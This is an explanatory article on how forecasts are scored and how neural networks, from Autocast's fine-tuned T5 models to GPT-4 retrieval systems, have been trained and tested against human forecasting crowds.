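# Neural networks as forecasters of world events and of AI progress

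## How forecasts are made and scored

In the research discussed here, a forecast is a probability that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance that a central bank will raise its interest rate by June. People have long made such forecasts, with or without statistics. Since 2021 researchers have also tried to get them from neural networks, which are programs controlled by millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. The first attempts fell far short of human forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. Hindustan Times reported that AI systems took three of the top five places, though the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Forecasters also try to predict how fast AI will improve and when it will match people across most cognitive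 work. Understanding these results requires knowing how forecasters arrive at probabilities and how those probabilities are scored.

### Statistical and judgmental forecasting

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes statistical from judgmental forecasting. In statistical forecasting, a model extends a series of past observations, such as monthly inflation or daily electricity demand. People build and tune the model but don't adjust its individual forecasts. This method works well when the record is long and the future resembles the past. In judgmental forecasting, a person weighs news, arguments and base rates (how often events of the same kind have happened before) and settles on a number. People usually use this method when the record is short or conditions have changed.

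When human judges and statistical algorithms can use the same data, the algorithms tend to predict better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies comparing the two and found that algorithms almost always matched or beat the human judges. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, accept that record for medicine and psychology but argue that world politics is different. An analyst who wants to predict the spillover from the Syrian civil war has only one such war to observe, and the earlier civil wars that might serve as precedents are few and unlike each other.

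Neural networks were first used for statistical forecasting because they learn from examples, and a long data series contains thousands of them, already in numbers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites several recent network designs for time series, then gives a question that such designs cannot handle: how likely is it that someone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years? The evidence is mostly text (treaties, speeches, histories, reports of troop movements), and networks could do little with it until they could read text on any subject.

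Both people and algorithms can forecast some questions. One research group asked its forecasters for the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019, showed them an algorithm's prediction, and combined the human and algorithmic forecasts, weighting them partly by past accuracy. According to Mellers and colleagues, the combination did better than the people alone.

### Questions, tournaments and crowds

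Most everyday predictions are too vague to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also claim that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles there had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

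A forecasting question concerns a future event and has written rules for how and when its answer will be settled. *Compromising improves forecasting* gives a 2011 example, which was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. A question's resolution is the point when its answer becomes known and scoring can begin. Forecasters also have to answer the question as it is written. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled a question on whether medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views instead answered whether Israel had killed him, and said no. Better forecasters saw that polonium could have got there in several ways and gave a higher probability that the teams would find it, which they did.

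In a tournament, many people forecast the answers to many such questions. They start on a set day, can revise as often as they like until a question closes, and are scored on their forecasts over the whole period, so being right early improves their score. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded it and had five university-based teams compete on hundreds of questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that the tournament collected over a million forecasts, on events that typically resolved within 12 months.

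The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won. Each year it picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, named them superforecasters and put them in teams. They were not intelligence professionals, and the volunteers included a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average the next year, although some experts had expected it to because they thought the superforecasters had merely been lucky. AI Impacts, drawing on Tetlock's book, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The word now covers anyone whom forecasting tournaments have identified as consistently among the most accurate.

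The superforecasters' advantage can be expressed in days of lead time. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) measured discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. According to the Hindustan Times's summary of the study, superforecasters discriminated between events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Other accounts give different figures. AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book, gives 300 days against 100, and Tetlock, in his 2015 class, cited another analysis that gave 400 against about 80. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports an even larger advantage. Users of the company's public site had larger errors 30 days before resolution than superforecasters had at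 any point up to 300 days before. This result is consistent with the others, though it comes from a company's white paper about its own forecasters.

Tetlock's earlier research, which AI Impacts quotes, found that the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance five years out.

A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts on one question, usually as a median or a weighted average. It works mainly because individual errors point in different directions and cancel. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result further from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. This last step, called extremizing, makes sense when people lean the same way on different evidence, because their combined evidence is stronger than their average suggests. That reasoning doesn't hold if they have all read the same article.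 Superforecasters' forecasts didn't need extremizing because they shared so much of what they knew. Whether extremizing is wise in general is disputed. One expert told AI Impacts that its success in the tournament now looks like a fluke, since it should usually produce small gains and occasionally a large loss.

Prediction markets produce a crowd forecast through trading. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.60 implies a probability of 60%. A trader who believes the probability is 75% expects to make 15 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. Kalshi and Polymarket work this way, whereas Metaculus polls forecasters for probabilities and combines them. Many economists expect markets to forecast better than polls because traders lose money when they are wrong. However, Mellers and colleagues report that in the IARPA tournament,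 the best polls, combined using the best methods, did as well as the markets or better. Economists replied that those markets did not use real money, and Tetlock conceded that the tournament had not shown superforecasters reliably beating deep, liquid markets.

### Scoring a probability

The official measure in the IARPA tournament was the Brier score, which is the squared difference (*f* − *o*)² averaged over questions, where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here it is defined as minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is again better, but some platforms reverse the sign.

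Suppose three forecasters give the same event 50%, 80% and 95%.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the baseline for knowing nothing. Going from 80% to 95% improves the score by less than 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.26 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, and later successes can still improve the average, but the logarithmic score for the same forecast is infinite. Tetlock described rules this severe as capital punishment, saying "you never come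 back if you say 1 and you're wrong".

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. Careers do not always reward that. In the discussion at Tetlock's class the psychologist Daniel Kahneman remarked that someone who believes 95% may find it optimal to say 100%, because the person who was certain and right becomes the one whom everybody consults. A little algebra shows why the Brier score discourages this. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

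*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The second term is a penalty for forecasts that differ from *p*, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If the chance in the example was really 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for the forecaster who said 80%, about 0.18 for the one who said 95%, and 0.25 for the one who said 50%, as it always is for a 50% forecast.

The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), remains even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and is that forecaster's expected score. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. With no change in skill, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score is 0.25 on questions where the true probability is 50%, 0.16 where it is 80%, and 0.0475 where it is 95%.

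A Brier score means little without the question set behind it, and scores from different sets cannot be compared. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares forecasts with a baseline of answering 50% to every question. Prediction markets beat the baseline by 0.04 Brier points on a set of sports questions. On Metaculus, the Pro Forecasters, whom the platform selects and pays for their track record there, beat it by 0.13. If the baseline scored 0.25 on both sets, a score of 0.15 would be far better than the markets' 0.21 on the sports questions but worse than the Pro Forecasters' 0.12 on Metaculus. Later contests address this by scoring rivals on the same questions or by adjusting for difficulty.

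Brier scores from different sources are not always directly comparable, because an older version of the score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", and so is twice as large. For a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time, a blog post accompanying AI Impacts' review gives a score of 0.32, while the version above gives 0.16.

A narrow win in a short forecasting contest is weak evidence of skill, because luck affects scores more than one might guess. Suppose that each of a set of independent events has an 80% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always answers 80% while an overconfident one always answers 95%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever fewer than one in eight of the events fail to happen. The chance of that is about one in five over 20 questions and about one in forty over 100.

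Calibration alone is not enough either. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Still, people can learn to be well calibrated. Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters, the usual example of good calibration. Zou and colleagues found that the crowd forecasts in their collection of tournament questions were also well calibrated.

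### Language models, backtests and live tests

Language models are the neural networks that brought machines into judgmental forecasting. Training on an enormous body of text teaches them to continue any text and gives them a broad but uneven knowledge of facts. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as old forecasting questions with their outcomes. When asked for a probability, a model can answer from what it learned in training, or a search program can first give it recent news articles.

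Researchers can test the accuracy of the probabilities in two ways. The first, a backtest, uses questions that have already resolved and limits the model to information from before the outcome. Zou and colleagues, who call this "retrodiction", note that people cannot practise this way, because nobody who knows how the Soviet Union ended can estimate the chance of its collapse as if it were still 1980. A model can do so if its training text ends early enough. A developer can quickly score thousands of forecasts, change the instructions, wipe the model's memory and run the same questions again, as Hindustan Times describes forecasting startups doing.

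Testing a model on questions that have already resolved is valid only if the model does not know the outcomes. Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches the model anyway. If researchers split their questions at random into a training set and a test set, a training question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus bill may reveal the answer to a test question about whether Trump will win the 2020 election. Zou and colleagues avoided this by splitting their questions by date, at mid-2021. Other problems are harder to remove. Karger and colleagues observe that published knowledge cutoffs are estimates, and that later stages of training can add newer facts. New models also have later cutoffs, so any fixed set of resolved questions becomes outdated, and companies have a financial incentive to tune their models to a test whose answers they can look up.

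A live test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, so the answers cannot leak. However, a forecast for next year takes a year to score, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model that made it. Karger and colleagues ask for some forecasts as far as ten years ahead, and the last of those from their first round in 2024 cannot be scored until 2034. Live results therefore come overwhelmingly from questions that resolve within weeks or months. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts over several years, but competent AI systems have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

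## Training networks on past tournament questions with Autocast

Forecasting questions that have already resolved can be used to train a network, provided it sees only news from before the outcome. Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) built one of the first large sets of such questions, *ForecastQA*. They paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read a news article from 2019 and write a question that the article answered but that nobody could have answered with certainty beforehand. Each question was dated the first day of the month in which its article appeared, and a network could read only articles from before that date. Other workers checked the questions, and the researchers dropped 31% of them because they were nearly impossible to guess or too easy to look up. The final set had 10,392 questions.

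The best network, a version of Google's language model BERT, got 60.1% of the questions right, compared with 37.8% for random guessing. Seven computer science students got 79.4% on a sample of 150 questions. News articles barely helped the networks, since BERT got 57.6% without any. When the researchers gave a smaller BERT the article each question was based on, it got 76.9%, so it could often find an answer in the text it was given. The best network's probabilities were also poor. On yes/no questions, its Brier score was 0.537 on the older scale that counts both outcomes, worse than the 0.5 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

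Zou and colleagues criticised the questions. The workers had no forecasting experience, and many of their questions were ambiguous or made no sense out of context, such as "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" Writing a question from a known answer can also give part of the answer away. One question asked who would drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019, so a forecaster could infer that somebody would. The human score is also questionable, because the students answered after the events. Jin and colleagues asked them to ignore what they knew and to skip any question where they couldn't, and the students skipped 28.3%.

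### Tournament questions and dated news

Zou and colleagues built their dataset, Autocast, from 6,707 questions that experienced forecasters had written for the public platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Some questions are true/false (will a Tesla drive itself fully by the end of 2021?), some are multiple-choice (how many vacancies will arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021?), and others ask for a number or a date. Each comes with its opening and closing dates, its answer if it has one, and the crowd forecast for each day in between. They also added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date, so that a program can replay a question day by day and give the network only the news available at the time.

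Autocast splits its questions by date to avoid the leakage that a random split would cause. The training set contains questions that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021, and the test set contains later ones. The network must therefore also cope with a changing world, as human forecasters must. Social questions, a category that includes Covid-19, grew from 12.6% of the training set to 28.2% of the test set. The main language model, Google's T5, was trained on text that predated 2020, so that text did not include the outcomes of the test questions.

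The researchers added negated copies of the true/false questions to make true and false answers equally common. The 775 true/false test questions therefore cover only about 390 separate events, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 775 independent questions.

### Two ways of reading the news

T5 has an encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes an answer from those lists. Zou and colleagues built two systems on T5. The simpler one, FiD Static, makes one forecast per question. A search formula called BM25 ranks articles by the words they share with the question, and a small network re-sorts the best matches. The program keeps ten articles from the whole period the question was open, shortens them and attaches the question to each. The encoder processes the ten texts separately, and the decoder then uses all the results together to produce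 an answer, a design called fusion-in-decoder (FiD). Training adjusts T5 to make the correct answer more probable.

FiD Temporal makes a forecast for every day that a question is open. Each day, it finds the one article that best matches the question, and the already trained FiD Static condenses the article and the question into a list of numbers. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, takes these lists as input in date order, instead of its usual words. GPT-2 was designed to predict each word from the words before it, and here it bases each day's forecast on that day's article and all the earlier ones, so the forecast can change as news comes in.

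### The crowd forecast as a training target

FiD Static learns from final answers alone. For FiD Temporal, the training target on day *t* is

target = (*c* + *o*) / 2,

where *c* is the crowd forecast on day *t* and *o* is the outcome. Suppose that the crowd gives an event 30% on day 20 and that the event later happens. The target for day 20 is (0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65. If the event does not happen, the target is 0.15.

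If the crowd is calibrated, the blended targets average out to the right probability over many questions, even though 0.65 looks too high for an event that the crowd considered unlikely. Out of 100 events that the crowd puts at 30%, 30 happen, and the average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30. Training on outcomes alone would give the same average, but each outcome is twice as far from it as the blended target is. Blending therefore gives the network a less noisy signal from the same number of questions. However, the network also picks up some of the crowd's mistakes. If events that the crowd puts at 30% happen 40% of the time, the average target is 0.35, halfway between the crowd's forecast and the true rate.

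Daily targets also help the network learn which news matters. Questions in Autocast are open for 130 days on average, and a single yes or no at the end does not show which of 130 articles should have changed the forecast. If the crowd moves from 40% to 70% on the day a court rules, the network can connect the rise with the article about the ruling. Still, the network learns far less from 130 daily targets than it would from 130 separate questions, because the crowd forecast changes little on most days.

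A network can also train on unresolved questions by using the crowd forecast as the target in place of the outcome. Nearly half the questions in Autocast were unresolved, some about events decades away. Zou and colleagues released them for this purpose but did not train their own networks on them. They warned that anyone who did would have to leave out crowd forecasts made after 11 May 2021, since those would reflect later news.

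Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that whether a crowd forecast or an outcome makes the better training target depends on how many similar events there are. Their example is a question from December 2023 on whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by the following June. Nobody could directly observe the flight's probability of success. A single outcome, 0 or 1, may be far from that probability, and a crowd forecast is likely to be closer. Over many similar events, however, the outcomes average out to the true frequency, while errors in the crowd forecasts may remain. Crowd forecasts are therefore the better target for rare events such as presidential elections, and outcomes for common ones. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained only on crowd forecasts will struggle to beat the crowd.

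In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested how much the noise in single outcomes matters. Levy trained a small language model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer, it reached about 75% accuracy. Levy then treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew a random "yes" or "no" with that chance, and rewarded the model for being close to the result. Accuracy was about 65%, no better than when the reward depended only on the format of the answer. Levy concluded that a model can probably learn from single outcomes but needs far more examples. Other groups have since trained forecasting models on outcomes with more success.

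Levy also trained small models on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. The estimates of one model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were closer to the market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. The test used prices rather than outcomes, so it shows that a small model can learn to imitate a market, which is easier than forecasting as well as one. Longer news summaries also helped Claude more than they helped the small models.

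### What the networks scored

Zou and colleagues measured accuracy on true/false and multiple-choice questions, so a correct forecast of 51% counted as much as one of 99%. For numerical questions, they rescaled each question's allowed range to run from 0 to 100 and measured how far the forecast was from the answer. The table also includes T5 trained on the same questions but without news.

| Forecaster | Parameters (billions) | True/false, % right | Multiple-choice, % right | Numerical error (lower is better) |
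|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 |
| T5, no news | 0.2 | 61.3 | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| T5, no news | 0.8 | 60.0 | 29.1 | 21.7 |
| T5, no news | 2.8 | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 |
| FiD Static | 0.2 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| FiD Static | 0.8 | 64.1 | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| FiD Static | 2.8 | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| FiD Temporal | 0.6 | 62.0 | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| FiD Temporal | 1.5 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 21.0 |
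| FiD Temporal | 4.3 | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 |
| Human crowd | – | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 |

Larger networks did better mainly when they were given news articles. With articles, FiD Static improved on all three kinds of question each time it grew. The largest T5, which had no articles, was slightly worse than the smallest on true/false and numerical questions, and better on multiple choice but still close to chance. The smallest FiD Static did worse than the smallest T5 on numerical questions, so the articles may have hurt its forecasts. FiD Temporal improved less consistently with size. Its largest version had the best multiple-choice and numerical scores of any network but did worse on true/false questions than its middle-sized version.

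The crowd targets did little for accuracy. On multiple choice, the largest FiD Temporal beat the largest FiD Static by 1.1 percentage points, or two questions out of 176. Zou and colleagues concluded that their way of using the crowd forecasts neither helped nor harmed the overall score. The probabilities did improve, however. Calibration error compares stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. On true/false and multiple-choice questions, it was 40% for the largest FiD Static, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd. FiD Temporal also used different articles and a different design, so the crowd targets may not explain the whole improvement, but a steadier target is a plausible reason for it.

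The best network scored 27 points below the crowd on true/false questions and 44 points below it on multiple choice. The crowd's score comes from its last forecast before each question closed, when the answer may have been nearly certain because questions often resolve soon after closing. The networks could read news up to the same point, so the crowd had no later information. But the comparison partly measures how well each side finds and uses late news that nearly settles the question. It doesn't show the gap two months earlier, when forecasting was harder. On questions open for at least two months, both the crowd and an ensemble of the two largest FiD Temporal networks became steadily more accurate as resolution approached.

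Later researchers have compared people and models at matching dates. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tests models that have no access to news, treats the closing price on the play-money market Manifold as an upper limit on what the human crowd can do. For a fairer comparison, it uses the market price on the date of each model's knowledge cutoff. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) records Polymarket prices for each date a question is open and excludes questions that were open for a week or less, so that models also have to forecast long before a question closes.

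### Ranges for numbers of very different sizes

Numerical forecasts can range from zero, for Supreme Court vacancies, to hundreds of millions, for Covid-19 cases. A single best guess does not show how uncertain the forecaster is, and Autocast had only 471 resolved numerical questions for training. Zou and colleagues therefore assembled IntervalQA, which has 32,200 training questions and 6,170 test questions with numerical answers, drawn from trivia, school mathematics and other existing collections. These questions give models practice in judging uncertainty about fixed quantities, but none is a forecasting question.

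For each question, the network gives a best guess and ten ranges around it, at confidence levels from 50% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. If it is calibrated, its 80% ranges contain the right answer 80% of the time. That check alone is too lenient when answers vary so much in size. Suppose the 80% ranges contain all the small answers but only 60% of the large ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the ranges contain 80% of the answers overall, so the network appears perfectly calibrated at that level.

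The researchers' measure catches this by sorting the questions by the size of the answer and dividing them into *b* groups of equal number. For a confidence level *L*, if *h* is the share of answers in a group that fall inside their ranges, the calibration error is

√[ (1/*b*) × Σ(*h* − *L*)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups. In the example it is √[(0.20² + 0.20²)/2] = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The final figure is the average over all ten confidence levels. A network could still do well by giving enormous ranges at the higher levels, so the researchers also reported the typical width of the ranges and, during training, penalised ranges that were wider than they needed to be.

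Across four sizes of DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, calibration error fell from 19.1 points for the smallest (22 million parameters) to 13.5 for the largest (304 million). The typical width of the predicted ranges fell from about 2,072 to 305, so the largest network was better calibrated even though its ranges were much narrower. These results cover only known quantities, and a network that is well calibrated on trivia may still be overconfident about next year's inflation.

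### Better article selection in Autocast++

FiD Static's search could find articles that shared a question's words but didn't help to answer it. *AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) kept the T5 design but changed how articles are selected and prepared. The program first collects 50 articles with BM25. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo then rates each article's relevance to the question from 0 to 4 several times, and the program averages the ratings. It multiplies this average by a weight that favours recent articles. The researchers based the weight on how quickly crowd forecasts typically improve at each stage of a question's life. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring articles, and gpt-3.5-turbo summarises them for the forecasting network.

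With the smallest network, at 0.2 billion parameters, true/false accuracy rose from FiD Static's 62.0% to 66.7%, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 29.6% to 43.8%, and numerical error fell from 24.5 to 19.8. This small network beat the largest FiD Static, which had 14 times as many parameters. Making it larger now added little, as the 2.8-billion-parameter version got 67.9% on true/false and 44.1% on multiple choice, still far below the crowd's accuracy.

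Yan and colleagues also tested the parts of their system separately. Summaries alone raised multiple-choice accuracy to 42.3%, and relevance ratings alone raised it to 39.8%. Just removing articles that scored poorly for relevance and recency from FiD Static's input raised its accuracy from 29.3% to 43.0%, apparently because many of those articles had been lowering accuracy. Going from 10 summaries to 30 helped slightly, but accuracy fell with 100. Training part of the network to follow the crowd's accuracy over time added only 0.3 points to the full system's multiple-choice score, less than one question in the test set.

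Some of the improvement may come from finding late articles that nearly state the answer. Yan and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about how many hurricanes of category 4 or above would form in the Atlantic between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The program found an article from 29 November reporting that there had been two category 5 hurricanes and that forecasters expected no more storms. A network could answer "two" from this article with almost no forecasting. Some knowledge of the outcomes could also have come from gpt-3.5-turbo's ratings or summaries. The researchers avoided newer models as forecasters because those models' training text might include events from the test period, but gpt-3.5-turbo was itself a newer model.

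Autocast's test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The training text of current models covers that period, so Autocast is no longer a fair test of their forecasting. Researchers testing whether GPT-4 could forecast with the help of a news search had to collect newer questions.

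## Language models that read the news before forecasting

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could write a reasoned forecast on almost any question without training on past tournaments. Researchers soon compared it with human crowds, first without access to news and then with a search program attached.

### GPT-4 without a news search

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a live Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 people. The tournament's 23 yes/no questions covered subjects such as the coup in Niger and a possible strike by US car workers. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, weigh reasons for and against, and consider base rates. GPT-4 could not search for news, but it received the background text that Metaculus publishes with each question and sometimes the crowd forecast.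 They compared its forecast with the crowd's median, typically from 37 people, at the end of the same day, so the crowd did not benefit from later updates.

GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd was closer to the outcome on 18 of the 23 questions, and a lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 did better than a flat 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, but the difference was not statistically significant. If GPT-4 were really no better than that forecast, a gap this large would still appear about 23% of the time. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's score runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, which includes both useless and fairly good forecasting.

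Schoenegger and Park suspected that GPT-4 kept too close to 50%, but found no clear statistical sign of it. Two other possible explanations were that GPT-4 knew little about recent events and that it made a single forecast while the crowd combined many. In 2024 another group gave language models recent news, and Schoenegger and Park, with new colleagues, combined the forecasts of several models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gave twelve newer models recent articles and questions from Metaculus, and eleven of them scored better than 0.25, the Brier score for always forecasting 50%.

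### From search queries to a final probability

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that reads the news before it forecasts, a step known as retrieval. They collected 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms and kept 5,516 yes/no questions after removing vague, personal and little-traded ones. The 914 test questions all opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and every training question had resolved by then.

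In this backtest, the system forecast each question on up to five dates, spaced further and further apart because forecasters are most active soon after a question opens. For a question open for 33 days, the dates are days 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The researchers calculated them from the official closing date and dropped any that fell after the question resolved. Spacing them between opening and resolution would have leaked information about the answer. A question such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket will lift off before 1 May resolves early only if the answer is yes, so an unusually early set of dates would have hinted at a launch.

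On each forecast date, the system prompts GPT-4 to write search queries in two ways, directly from the question and after breaking it into smaller questions. For an election, the direct prompt leads to searches for polls, while the smaller questions lead to searches about campaign finances or the economy. The system sends the queries to two news services and takes the top ten articles for each query, using only articles published between the question's opening and the forecast date.

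Many of these articles are irrelevant and could mislead the forecaster, so GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, rates each one's relevance from 1 to 6 based on the headline and first 250 words. The program discards articles rated below 4. Using only the opening saves about 70% of the cost, but the ratings are rough. In a check on 169 articles, GPT-3.5 kept 73% of those that GPT-4 rated relevant after reading the full text, and about a third of the articles it kept were not relevant. GPT-3.5 then summarizes each remaining article in 100 words or fewer, and the forecasting models receive the 15 most relevant summaries.

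Following the reasoning prompt, the model restates the question in more detail, lists reasons for "no" and for "yes", and rates the strength of each. It then gives an initial probability, checks whether it is too confident or not confident enough, checks the base rate, and gives a final probability.

The system collects six forecasts this way, three from GPT-4 with different reasoning prompts and three from a fine-tuned GPT-4. It then averages them, giving half weight to the one furthest from the median. On a separate set of questions the researchers used to choose prompts and settings, averaging improved the Brier score only from 0.168 to 0.165. The six forecasts came from closely related models, which probably made many of the same errors.

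### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

The fine-tuned model learned from forecasts that other language models had made on the training questions. For each question and date, Halawi and colleagues generated 16 forecasts, one for each combination of two sets of articles, four reasoning prompts and two models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. They kept a forecast, along with its written reasoning, only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's. This gave them thousands of training examples without anyone having to write the reasoning by hand.

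Selecting winners in this way can teach overconfidence. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance, that probability is right, and the event happens. Forecasts of 70% and 99% both beat the crowd, and the 99% forecast scores best. Halawi and colleagues therefore dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's. They also set the training target halfway between the model's forecast and the crowd's. In the example, they would drop the 99% forecast and keep the 70% forecast with a target of 65%. As with the blended targets in Autocast, the model learns to stay fairly close to the crowd.

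Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed the selection. To limit the cost, the researchers trained GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent of these. They left the step-by-step instructions out of the training examples so that the model would learn which reasoning suits each question.

### How close the system came to the crowd

The researchers also ran the system with parts removed, to find out what each part contributed.

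| Forecaster | Brier score on the test questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt, no news | 0.208 |
| GPT-4, the system's reasoning prompts, no news | 0.206 |
| GPT-4, reasoning prompts and news | 0.186 |
| Full system, with the fine-tuned model added | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Weighted average of crowd (80%) and system (20%) | 0.146 |

News accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 0.208 to 0.179, and fine-tuning accounts for another 0.007. The elaborate reasoning prompts add almost nothing without news. Fine-tuning also helped a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which scored 0.183 on its own with news, about the same as GPT-4 without fine-tuning.

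A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-4 alone closed about 40% of the gap between that score and the crowd's, and the full system closed about 70%. The system's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the crowd. This 5.5-point gap is far smaller than the 27-point gap between the best Autocast network and its crowd. Halawi and colleagues say their questions were harder, since their crowd was right less often than Autocast's. Timing probably explains part of the difference between the crowds, because Halawi and colleagues scored forecasts throughout the time a question was open, whereas Autocast used the crowd's last forecast before closing.

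The system did worse than the crowd mainly when the answer was nearly certain. One question asked whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign his seat by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the system had articles reporting that he had announced nothing. The crowd put the probability at 1%, but the system put it at 20%. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge.

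They then used the separate set of questions to look for conditions in which the system did best, and checked those conditions on the test set. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. On the first three dates the gap narrowed only to 0.024, and it did not narrow when there were at least five relevant articles. All three conditions held for 22% of the forecasts, and on those the system beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247.

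This win is modest. Both scores are close to 0.25, so neither side knew much about these questions. The lead is a little over 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two, and the researchers note that their standard errors are probably too small because forecasts on the same question are related. The advantage on uncertain questions was also much larger, at 0.199 to 0.246, on the set where they found it. The selection rule requires knowing the crowd's forecast first, so it is more useful for supplementing a crowd than for replacing one.

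### Newer models and expert forecasters

In June 2024, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* reported that language models did not yet consistently outperform people. But in August, Hsieh, Fu and Chen claimed in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* that their system was competitive with human forecasts and could beat them. Their models could search again after reading the first results and could run numerical simulations. Later developers have added supervisor models to reconcile conflicting forecasts, and have recalibrated the final probabilities. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), such systems must also decide which sources and tools to use and when to stop searching.

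Researchers still use Halawi and colleagues' basic sequence. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a small OpenAI model forecast 15 live Metaculus events. In each run, it searched six times for background and then estimated the probability three times, from different angles.

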